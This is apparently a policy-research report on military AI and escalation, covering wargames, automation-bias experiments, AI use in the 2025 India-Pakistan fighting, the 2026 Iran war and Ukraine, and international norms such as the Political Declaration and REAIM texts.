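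For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND ran a wargame in which players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also loosened human control to show resolve, so a government in a tense moment might see strict control as a sign of weakness. RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. RAND calls the work exploratory, and one game cannot show whether the same players would have escalated less with slower weapons.

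Automation can also make a threat more frightening. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably destroy the state that made it. Schelling's answer was a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state lets the danger rise beyond its full control. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether handing the launch decision to a computer makes a threat more frightening in this way. In its scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacks its forces there with missiles or aircraft. Putin keeps the final decision in one version, and an AI system launches automatically in the other.

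In the first survey, of 800 members of the British public, respondents rated the chance of Russian nuclear use over 12 percentage points higher when the launch system was automatic. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9% to 20%. But between 42% and 47% of respondents supported using force, depending on the version. If the automatic system had launched as threatened, using force would have started a nuclear war.

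The second survey, of about 1,060 people, used milder wording. In the third, 117 British members of parliament read both versions in random order. Schwartz and Horowitz report some support for their theory in all three surveys but call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". In their scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government could seldom be so sure, and its doubts would weaken the threat. If the effect is real, a state that wants to coerce others has a reason to give up human control precisely because doing so is dangerous.

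### Following a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use a machine's advice in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of their wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and they could change their answer.

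People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. They did so 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology and more knowledge teaches them its limits. However, these figures count every change of answer, including sensible ones, so they measure reliance on advice more than automation bias.

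Automation bias has contributed to deaths in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated functions that track aircraft and tell friend from foe. The human crews made things worse by using the automatic settings by default, and they did not stop the launches.

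Training might improve judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. The advice was wrong in about half of the easier rounds, so cadets adopted roughly 8% of the wrong recommendations and the survey group 18%.

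The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested as when testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, which is plausible, but comparing the cadets with the public can't prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The public also had more reason to take advice, because they scored only 52% in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, while the cadets scored 77%. The difference between the groups did persist after a statistical adjustment for practice scores.

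Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that undue distrust is more common than undue trust. That figure is probably misleading. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so 45% would mean that people rejected about nine in ten of the correct recommendations. The figure seems to include rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

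Undue distrust of machines can still be deadly. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

An undergraduate thesis summarised in *AI-nuclear integration* tested whether seeing an AI adviser make an obvious mistake reduces automation bias. Its 113 participants judged five invented nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators and a time limit of under two minutes. In the last crisis the indicators looked reassuring, but a simulated AI adviser put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first. A nuclear strike was launched by 31.4% of participants whose adviser had been reliable in the first four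 crises, 8.8% of those with no adviser, and 9.1% of those whose adviser had already raised one obviously unreasonable alarm.

Those percentages represent about 11, 3 and 4 people, and 68% of all participants reported no relevant expertise. Nobody received the same advice from a human, so some of the effect may be deference to advisers in general. The experiment also did not test a case where the machine was right and the indicators were misleading, so it is unclear whether showing people a failure taught them to judge the advice better or merely to ignore it.

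### What this means for human approval

A rule that a person must approve each attack reduces accidents only if that person notices the machine's mistakes. The patrol-boat example in the first section assumed that reviewers miss 10% of them, and the aircraft test suggests that trained people can do this well when the pictures are clear. But participants in the test gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an officer approving a strike usually starts from the machine's proposal. Officers who start that way will probably catch fewer errors. Commanders could require them to classify a target before the software shows its label, but this takes time, which is scarce in a crisis.

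Better software may also make reviewers worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If an upgrade halves the software's errors but reviewers miss twice the share of those that remain, just as many mistaken attacks go ahead.

The 2003 shootdowns suggest that the wording of a rule requiring human approval matters less than daily practice. A battery could comply with the rule while its crew trusted the automatic setting out of habit. Training, default settings and the time allowed for each decision would determine whether the approval was a real check. The rule would not have helped aboard the Vincennes, because people made the mistake there.

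### Whose choices the experiments measured

Horowitz and Kahn defended studying the general public by arguing that junior personnel identify aircraft and should do it no differently from ordinary people. The cadets' results cast doubt on this. Experienced officers may differ from cadets too, since they have worked with such systems for years and may have learned either to question them or to stop checking them.

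Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 pairs of experiments in which elites and the public generally responded in the same way to a change in the scenario. The two groups can still start from very different views, and earlier work found large gaps between them in support for using nuclear weapons. A public survey may therefore show which way automation shifts opinion but not how close a leader is to using force.

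Officers may also be more aggressive than the politicians they advise. All three of Lin-Greenberg's teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. Yet when North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, President Nixon mobilised forces but launched no strike. President Kennedy also showed restraint over Cuba in 1962. If presidents often show restraint even when crews die, replacing crews with machines may reduce escalation by less than the wargames suggest. But when Iran shot down a US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard and the United States responded with a cyberattack, which is broadly consistent with the wargames.

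Apart from the nine-country survey, most subjects were American or British. None of these studies tested Chinese or Russian officers, whose reactions would matter just as much in a crisis with the United States.

### What nobody has tested

None of these researchers tested whether teams make different choices in a crisis when they have a control on weaponised AI, such as required human approval, a hotline or an agreed rule for drones. The training in the undergraduate thesis comes closest, but the participants were individuals answering a survey.

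CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran a wargame about controls, which Breaking Defense describes in *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. In the game, the United States and China both deployed large numbers of uncrewed vessels and aircraft during a crisis in the South China Sea. The expert participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for such systems even if China refused to. Their reasons may be sound, but this was their opinion, and the game did not show that players with rules escalated less.

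A proper test would randomly assign teams to play the same crisis with or without a control, and would let them abandon the control when they started to lose. Testing two controls separately and together would take four versions of the game. Ten games of each version, with four players per game, would require 160 people, or 320 with an opposing team in every game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne proposes using language models to play the thousands of games that would be too expensive with people, but those games cannot show whether a frightened officer would keep to a rule.

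## What have recent wars shown about AI and escalation?

Wars show how armed forces use AI under real pressure, but governments have reasons to publicise their AI when it works and keep quiet when it fails. Armed forces used AI alongside ordinary drones and missiles in three recent conflicts that have left enough of a public record to examine: four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, the US and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, and Russia's war in Ukraine. AI escalated one of these wars only if some increase in violence would not have happened without AI.

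### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Christopher Clary reconstructs what followed in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). Pakistan apparently shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. According to Indian officials, Pakistan then sent waves of drones over northern and western India on two successive nights, and India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars with its own drones in response. On the night of 9–10 May, the two sides fired missiles at each other's airbases. The fighting killed somewhat fewer than 200 people before a ceasefire took effect on the afternoon of 10 May.

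Most of the detail about AI comes from one Indian officer, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems at the time. He told reporters that AI had shortened the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* reports that the army gave its software 26 years of data on Pakistani military movements and that, with live feeds added, the software could predict with 94% accuracy where a gun or missile unit would be on the border. Sahni said that a human stayed in the loop. The 94% figure was given without a definition of accuracy, and Sahni was judging his own department's work.

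Sahni's examples mostly concern artillery near the border. The army also appears to have struck seven of the nine sites on 7 May, so its AI may have helped there too. South Asian Voices (2026) claims that India used AI targeting to strike major cities and military installations, which goes beyond Sahni's statement. Airbases are large, fixed sites that any air force can find on a map. The strikes deep in Pakistan on 7 May hit Muridke and Bahawalpur, two cities whose links to anti-India militant groups had been public for decades, so India did not need AI to find them. Clary thinks India chose them as a political signal.

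Leaders also set the pace of the conflict. India waited 15 days after the massacre before it struck. India's Press Information Bureau says the air force completed its mission in 23 minutes, but each side then took between a few hours and a day to respond to the other. Software that saved minutes in aiming probably had little effect on decisions that took this long.

The Harpy, a radar-hunting drone, meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system. According to Indian press reports, India sent Harpys and a newer relative, the Harop, against Pakistani radars on 8 May 2025. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* describes both as capable of autonomous strikes. If the Harpys worked as designed, one nuclear-armed state attacked another with autonomous weapons. But the weapons' autonomy does not seem to be what alarmed Pakistan. Clary suggests that Pakistanis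 saw the attack as escalation because it reached Karachi and Lahore, their two largest cities. Pakistan's military had also publicly denied the drone attack that India said it was answering, so India's response looked like fresh aggression.

Ordinary drones may have contributed more to escalation than any AI did. India reported little damage from hundreds of Pakistani drones, many of them cheap models apparently meant to clutter radars and probe defences. Yet Air Marshal Bharti, who directed India's air operations, said afterwards that these "relentless attacks" had persuaded its leaders to strike "where it would hurt", at Pakistan's airbases. This official justification deserves some suspicion, but if it is accurate, drones that did little damage provoked the biggest escalation of the conflict. Players in the wargames described in the previous section showed restraint after the loss of a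 single drone, but they did not face hundreds of drones arriving at night.

*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 experts and former officials from the two countries and concludes that the escalation was mainly deliberate. Former officials have an interest in describing a crisis as under control, and Brookings urges scepticism about such claims, calling much of what happened "improvisational and opportunistic". The most dangerous moment was probably India's strike on the Nur Khan airbase, near the headquarters that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that they had not been aiming at nuclear facilities, but Pakistan could have read the strike as preparation to destroy its nuclear command. Escalation caused by that misreading would have been inadvertent. People chose the target, so a rule about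 AI would not have prevented the strike.

Outside weapons, AI did contribute disinformation. McClafferty describes fabricated videos and audio clips in which Indian officials apologised to Pakistan and Pakistani leaders conceded defeat. According to The Tribune (2026), Wan (2026) warns in the SIPRI paper *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* that, amid such disinformation, the conflict could have "easily spiralled" towards a nuclear clash. This is a judgement about what might have happened, and nobody has traced a military decision to a fake.

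### The call that ended the fighting

The restraints on India and Pakistan in May 2025 were all older than military AI. Crewed aircraft stayed on their own side of the border, and neither army tried to seize territory. Both countries kept to their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, although it does not cover airbases near nuclear forces. The United States pressed both governments to stop fighting.

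The ceasefire came through a hotline between the two directors-general of military operations, who run operations for each army. India says it had already used the line on 7 May to explain that its strikes were limited, but Pakistan still retaliated. On the morning of 10 May, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio apparently secured the Pakistani army chief's agreement to seek a ceasefire. According to the timeline Indian officials gave parliament, the Pakistani director-general rang at 9.15 a.m. and his Indian counterpart, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, did not answer. India says Ghai was in meetings, while Clary thinks it more likely that the government was still deciding what he should say. The two men spoke briefly at 1.15 p.m., and at 3.30 p.m. they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Both governments accept that this call settled the ceasefire, as The Independent reports, but Pakistan credits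 American diplomacy and India plays it down.

McClafferty's interviewees pointed out that the phone line depends on political leaders who are ready to stop. It also takes time to work. More than six hours passed between the first call and the agreement, and the two governments could tolerate the delay because people on each side were still deciding when to fire next. Automated forces might have fired again before Ghai answered the phone.

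### Iran, 2026

The war on Iran provides much more evidence of AI in use. Wang (2026), in *Could military AI use be on the agenda*, writes that the US military used AI more extensively there than in any earlier war. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the system gathers satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals onto one map, and computer vision marks possible targets. An officer selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft or other units that could strike it, based on distance, time and fuel, and the officer orders the strike in the same program. Anthropic's model Claude, which joined the system in late 2024, helps users query the data. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role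 in the War on Iran*, adds that commanders can have the combined system list targets by type and rank them by importance.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. AI's contribution is less certain. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, called the opening nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Jewish World Review. The 2003 assault had no Maven, so the two comparisons can't be measuring the same thing. The Pentagon and Palantir, which builds Maven, declined to comment on the system's performance to Al-Monitor (2026). Al-Monitor then wrote that Maven's central role "can be assumed". Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping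 use of AI in warfare* (2026) also finds it unclear exactly how American forces used the system.

The only evidence on who approved the strikes comes from official statements. According to *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026), Cooper said that a human always makes the final decision, and his spokesman said that AI screens incoming data so that analysts can concentrate on verification. Defense One (2026) reports that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, and that a lawyer advises the commander during the targeting process. None of these statements includes how long reviewers spent on each target or how often they rejected one.

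An American exercise suggests how little time people could have to review each target. In 2023–24, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If 20 people worked for 24 hours on 1,000 targets, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's time, for everything from finding it to legal review. With 2,000 staff, each would get 48 hours. The staff in the Iran war was presumably much larger than 20, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. Even so, the system is attractive because it needs fewer people, and that leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake.

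On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. According to a preliminary US military assessment that Klare describes, the school had once been part of a military base, and intelligence maps had not been updated to show the change. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Klare considers AI's part in the strike unclear, while Defense One argues that Maven moved targets along faster than people could validate them. The officials and Defense One could both be right, because an outdated map is a human error and a faster process gives people less time to find it.

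In none of these accounts did the war widen because of the school strike or anything the software did. American commanders wanted to hit a great many targets quickly, and Maven helped them do it, so the war became more intense than it might otherwise have been, but by their choice. AI may also have influenced the decision to go to war, though this is harder to detect. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argues that software that cuts the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete, and a leader who believes this may be readier to start a war. No public evidence shows whether American or Israeli leaders reasoned this way.

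The rule that a human must decide on each strike did not limit the number of strikes. A supplier's objections did not slow the campaign either. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites press reports that American forces relied on Anthropic's model Claude hours after the Pentagon blacklisted the company in a dispute over its limits on military use.

### Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI mostly helps with the last stage of a drone attack. A pilot flies the drone by video link, picks a target and locks on to it. When jamming cuts the link, the software keeps the drone heading for that target. The software covers 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The Kyiv Independent compares the technique to focus tracking in a digital camera. The pilot has therefore approved the target before the software takes over, and the software steers for only seconds.

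Ukraine contracted for nearly 2 million drones in 2024, but only about 10,000 (0.5%) are known to have used AI guidance. The true number may have been higher, and it has probably grown since. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted in Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said that both sides already had fuller autonomy but did not use it widely. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise found that AI-enabled systems typically do not find, select and attack targets on their own, and the Institute for the Study of War found that they still needed an operator's guidance.

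An unconfirmed report says fully autonomous drones have killed soldiers in Ukraine. In June 2026, a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry told New Scientist about a test two years earlier in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area (*Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar, where the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight, in what their makers called "Terminator mode". According to Tom's Hardware, Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, so the test either came before the ban or broke it.

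If the test happened, Russia did not visibly react to a step that many campaigners regard as momentous. Russia may not have cared, or it may not have known. A drone that chooses its own target looks much like a piloted one to the soldiers under attack, and a state cannot treat a step as escalation if it does not notice it.

The war is putting pressure on Ukraine's ban. Jamming gives armed forces a strong reason to use drones without a remote pilot, and Tom's Hardware reports that officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rule. This fits CNAS's finding that restraint on new weapons often collapses in wartime. The violence in Ukraine was already so great when these drones appeared that it is hard to see how they could have escalated it further.

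### Has AI escalated nothing, or has nobody noticed?

The simplest reading of the three wars is that AI has made attacks faster without causing escalation. Governments chose to start or widen the fighting, usually taking hours or days to decide, and explained their reasons in public. The evidence supports this reading well for the largest steps, such as India's strikes on the airbases.

A small escalation that began with a software error might never become public. The lack of known cases is therefore good evidence that none happened only if outsiders would probably have learned of one.

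chance of seeing no case = (1 − chance that AI escalates a war × chance that outsiders find out)^number of wars

Finding no case of AI causing escalation in three wars with poor disclosure can't rule out even a large effect. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that AI causes some escalation in one war in five, and that outsiders find out 30% of the time. The chance that they learn of no case in three wars is then (1 − 0.2 × 0.3)³, or about 83%. If AI caused escalation in half of all such wars, the chance would still be 61%. If outsiders always found out, these chances would fall to 51% and 13%.

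Disclosure in these wars was poor. Pakistan denied sending drones on nights when witnesses filmed Indian air defences firing, India refused to say whether it had lost aircraft, and the Ukrainian test went unreported for two years. But journalists identified Indian crash sites within days, and by 11 March American officials were explaining the school strike to the press. Outsiders are fairly good at finding out what a weapon hit, but poor at finding out why. The ruins of a school look the same whether software mislabelled it or a map was out of date, and only the armed force that fired has the logs. Hidden cases are therefore plausible, but that is not evidence that any have occurred.

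### Why a war says little about a crisis

Even complete records of these wars would not show what AI might do in a crisis before any shooting starts. In the patrol-boat example, an error mattered because the other side might respond with force. In a war, the other side is already using force, so one more mistaken strike may not escalate the conflict. The missile that hit the school in Minab was one of more than 1,000 strikes that day, but a similar missile landing during a tense standoff could have started a war.

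Intentions are also clearer in a war than in a crisis. Iran did not need to work out whether the United States meant to attack it, whereas a government in a crisis may have to judge from a single incident whether an attack was ordered or caused by a malfunction. The war on Iran also did not test how a nuclear-armed opponent of similar strength to the United States would react. The case that worries theorists most is AI systems on opposing sides responding to each other faster than their commanders can follow, and nobody has documented this in any of the three wars.

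Wars also put software under unusual strain, because enemies jam it and commanders accept risks they would refuse in peacetime. The software has caused no known disaster under these conditions, which is mildly reassuring about its reliability but offers little reassurance about how leaders would interpret a failure.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the most relevant case, because it followed two weeks of tension between nuclear-armed states that were not yet at war. But AI seems to have had only a small part in it. Better evidence about accidents comes from 2022, when India mistakenly launched a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan in peacetime and Pakistan did not retaliate. Several of McClafferty's interviewees thought that a similar accident in May 2025 could have sent the crisis out of control. Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be 'more dangerous', analysts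 warn* cites the American scholar Elizabeth Threlkeld, who argues that the risk is shifting from deliberate escalation towards miscalculation as each country buys weapons to fill the gaps that the 2025 fighting exposed.

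## Do non-binding norms restrain military AI?

Five weeks after India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire in May 2025, Pakistan hosted a regional meeting in Islamabad on the responsible use of military AI. Pakistan later endorsed the international guidelines that the meeting helped to prepare, but India did not. The guidelines have no legal force, so they can matter in a crisis only if non-binding norms influence what states do.

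### How a norm can influence a state

A norm can give states a shared vocabulary. If two navies mean the same thing by "human approval", each knows what the other has promised. Reputation can also matter, because other states are less likely to believe a government that has broken a public promise. Armed forces can write a norm into manuals and exercises, and after some years officers follow it out of habit, even if they don't know which declaration it came from.

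A norm also gives other governments a standard for judging an incident. If an autonomous patrol boat fires on a foreign ship, the ship's government can ask whether the boat's owner had tested the software and whether anyone could have switched it off. With good answers, the owner could more easily convince that government that the attack was an accident.

*International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (CIGI, 2024) draws on the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink to explain how norms spread. A few "norm entrepreneurs" propose a rule and persuade others to accept it. Once enough key states do, more follow, and eventually compliance becomes routine. A norm is more likely to take hold if states find it acceptable, others can check compliance, and someone can penalise violations. Some states endorse a norm only for the good publicity and don't change their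 behaviour, which is known as "norm signalling".

The nuclear taboo is the most hopeful precedent, since the nuclear-armed states have kept to it without accepting a legal ban. But a navy's failure to test its software is invisible to outsiders, unlike a nuclear explosion.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the difficulty as a "prisoner's dilemma" in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). In a hypothetical example, two rival navies have new targeting software, and each can test it fully or field it early. The numbers are the value of each outcome to the navy making the choice.

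| | Rival tests fully | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| Navy tests fully | 3 | 0 |
| Navy fields early | 4 | 1 |

Each navy scores one point more by fielding early than by testing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore field early and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both tested. Suppose a norm damages the reputation of a navy that fields early, lowering its score by two points. Fielding early then scores 2 if the rival tests and −1 if the rival also fields early. Either way, that is one point less than testing scores, so both navies test.

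A crisis can undo this by raising the value of being the only navy to field early. If that value rises from 4 to 8, a navy that expects its rival to test does better by rushing, even after the loss of reputation. The norm also fails if only one navy has accepted it, because the rival fields early regardless. The navy that signed then gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have had without the norm, which is a reason not to sign before one's rivals do.

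The example exaggerates the conflict, because armed forces also have selfish reasons to test. Software that mistakes friend for foe endangers the side using it, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003. A norm of testing is therefore easy to keep, but it may change little because armed forces already have reason to test.

### The declarations and who supports them

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. Its endorsers agree that states should test military AI rigorously, give it well-defined uses, train the people who use it and have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems. They also undertake to release "appropriate information" about how they are doing this. The declaration had 47 endorsing states by November 2023, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global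 Militaries*, an article from the Pentagon's news service.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits that year, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which include companies and academics as well as governments. Around 60 states endorsed the Call to Action at the first summit, in The Hague. China was among them, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, a Blueprint for Action had 61 supporters, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reported that the United States endorsed it, but China and about 30 other governments at the summit did not.

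Support was much lower at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states present signed the outcome document, Pathways to Action, and neither the United States nor China did. More states have signed since, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states on the list, which does not include Russia, India, Israel or North Korea.

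A norm meant to calm a confrontation works best if both sides have accepted it, and few pairs of rivals are on the Spanish list. Ukraine has signed without Russia, Armenia without Azerbaijan, South Korea without North Korea, and Japan and the Philippines without China. Greece and Türkiye have both signed, but they are already allies in NATO. Five of the 27 EU members have not signed, and four of them (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) border Russia. They may have stayed out for other reasons, and Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, did sign. But the pattern roughly fits the example of the two navies.

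According to Dawn, delegates at A Coruña also said that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

Far more states support the resolutions on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea have taken to the UN General Assembly every year since 2024. In the First Committee, which handles disarmament and security, the 2024 vote was 159 to 2 with 5 abstentions, according to HCSS. The 2025 vote was 166 to 5 with 5 abstentions. On 30 October 2026, 171 states voted in favour, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026).

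These resolutions mostly ask states to keep talking. The 2025 resolution set up a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, and the latest provides for a "structured dialogue". In Geneva, many participants warned that faster combat decisions make unintended escalation more likely. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that proposals ranged from a legal ban on AI in targeting to simple exchanges of information. Russia rejected anything binding, the United States did not attend, and participants largely agreed only that more talks would be useful.

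The United States was a sponsor of the first UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, as the draft of *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) shows, but a year later it voted against a resolution on the subject, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) quotes the US explanation that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology.

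China's position is less clear. The United Nations did not record it as opposing or abstaining when the full Assembly voted in December 2025. In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged all parties to seek consensus on regulating military AI. China may object more to the REAIM summits as a forum than to rules themselves, or it may prefer a forum where agreement takes longer.

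### What the texts would change in a crisis

Most provisions in these texts concern the laws of war, accountability or good management. The last measure in the Political Declaration bears most directly on escalation. It calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

In the patrol-boat example, with the original figures for review and retaliation, a cluster of a hundred errors in one afternoon produces an expected 0.5 escalations. If officers notice the problem and switch the software off after ten errors, the expected number falls to 0.05.

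To switch off its boats, the navy must notice that something is wrong, still have a radio link to them, and be willing to withdraw them in the middle of a standoff, when switching them off may look more dangerous than leaving them on. A safeguard that acts by itself avoids some of these problems. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, give the example of automatic self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react faster than a person monitoring the launch could. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the Declaration.

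The Declaration also calls for training against automation bias, which would reduce the share of errors that reviewers miss. But the Declaration does little to reassure a rival. One measure calls for development methods that defence personnel can audit, and Steene and Jenks explain that this means a state's own personnel. Outsiders can rely only on what each government chooses to release.

REAIM (2026) lists escalation and loss of control among the risks of military AI, but its Pathways to Action has no clause on switching systems off. It also omits the Blueprint's commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes. It usefully adds that human involvement in decision-support systems should take account of training and fatigue. Fatigue is likely to be worst in a long crisis. It also recommends that states keep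 audit trails and have a way to report incidents, which would help a government explain an accident.

The most relevant paragraph in Pathways to Action mentions crisis-communication arrangements between states that would reduce the risk of unintended escalation. However, it only "invites" states to take confidence-building measures "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate", including "considering" such arrangements, so a government could do nothing and still claim to have followed the text.

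Neither document limits how fast an autonomous weapon may return fire or how close it may get to a rival's forces. Their provisions mainly address accidental escalation, so they would not have prevented a deliberate strike such as India's on the Nur Khan airbase.

Safety measures can reduce risk even when only one side adopts them. If two navies cause equally many mistaken attacks and one of them halves its own, the total falls by a quarter even if the other changes nothing. This supports the view of the experts in the CNAS and Hoover wargame that the United States should adopt safety rules even without China. The same reasoning does not apply to restraint that gives the rival an advantage, such as waiting for a human decision before returning fire.

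### Have norms changed what states do?

The most direct evidence comes from five regional consultations that UNIDIR facilitated in 2025, ahead of the A Coruña summit. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* found that states in every region reported progress since 2024. They had developed or reviewed national AI strategies and defence-specific frameworks, and identified good practices in procurement and legal review. Afina credits the "catalytic effect" of sustained regional dialogue.

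This is plausible, but governments were describing their own progress to the organisers of the process. South Korea and Spain, which hosted two of the three summits, paid for the study. AI was also advancing so quickly that many defence ministries would have written policies anyway. France, for example, created a defence AI agency in 2024, the year of the Seoul summit, but *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project that UNIDIR commissioned, traces the agency to a 2019 strategy.

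A fairer test would compare how states that endorsed a norm and states that did not changed over the same period. Suppose that, after a summit, the number of states with a defence AI policy rose from 10 to 16 among 20 endorsers and from 2 to 8 among 20 non-endorsers. Both groups gained six, so the summit would seem to have added nothing, even though more endorsers have a policy.

In some cases, national policy clearly shaped the norm. According to Steene and Jenks, the Declaration's measure on unintended bias comes from a Pentagon ethical principle and closely matches one of NATO's. Their example of senior oversight is a review that a Pentagon directive already required. The United States therefore had to change little to follow the Declaration. The Declaration could still have changed practice in countries without such rules, which is what its supporters hoped for.

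Within three years of writing the most specific of the international texts, the United States had stopped supporting the effort, and it faced no obvious consequences for doing so. According to Hiebert, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. Yet Admiral Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, still said that a human always made the final decision on a strike. If that is true, some human control outlasted American support for the texts, perhaps because the armed forces already worked that way.

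The closest thing to visible restraint is Ukraine's reported ban on fully autonomous targeting of people. Ukraine has endorsed Pathways to Action, but it also depends on foreign weapons, which gives it other reasons to keep such a ban. The ban is therefore weak evidence that the summits had an effect.

Survey experiments could isolate a norm's effect on officers' opinions. Researchers could tell half of a group of officers that their country had endorsed a declaration on testing, ask all of them whether to field an untested system during a crisis, and compare the answers. None of the experiments described earlier did this. Even a clear effect would not show that norms restrain governments, because a government that feared losing a war might overrule its officers.

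### Critics and defenders

Critics focus on the absence of the strongest military powers. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, questions whether such agreements have any practical effect when those powers openly sideline them. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official quoted by Hiebert, warns of a "growing gap" between international discussion, which emphasises risks, and how fast armed forces are adopting AI. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued that the Blueprint would achieve little unless countries committed resources to carrying it out.

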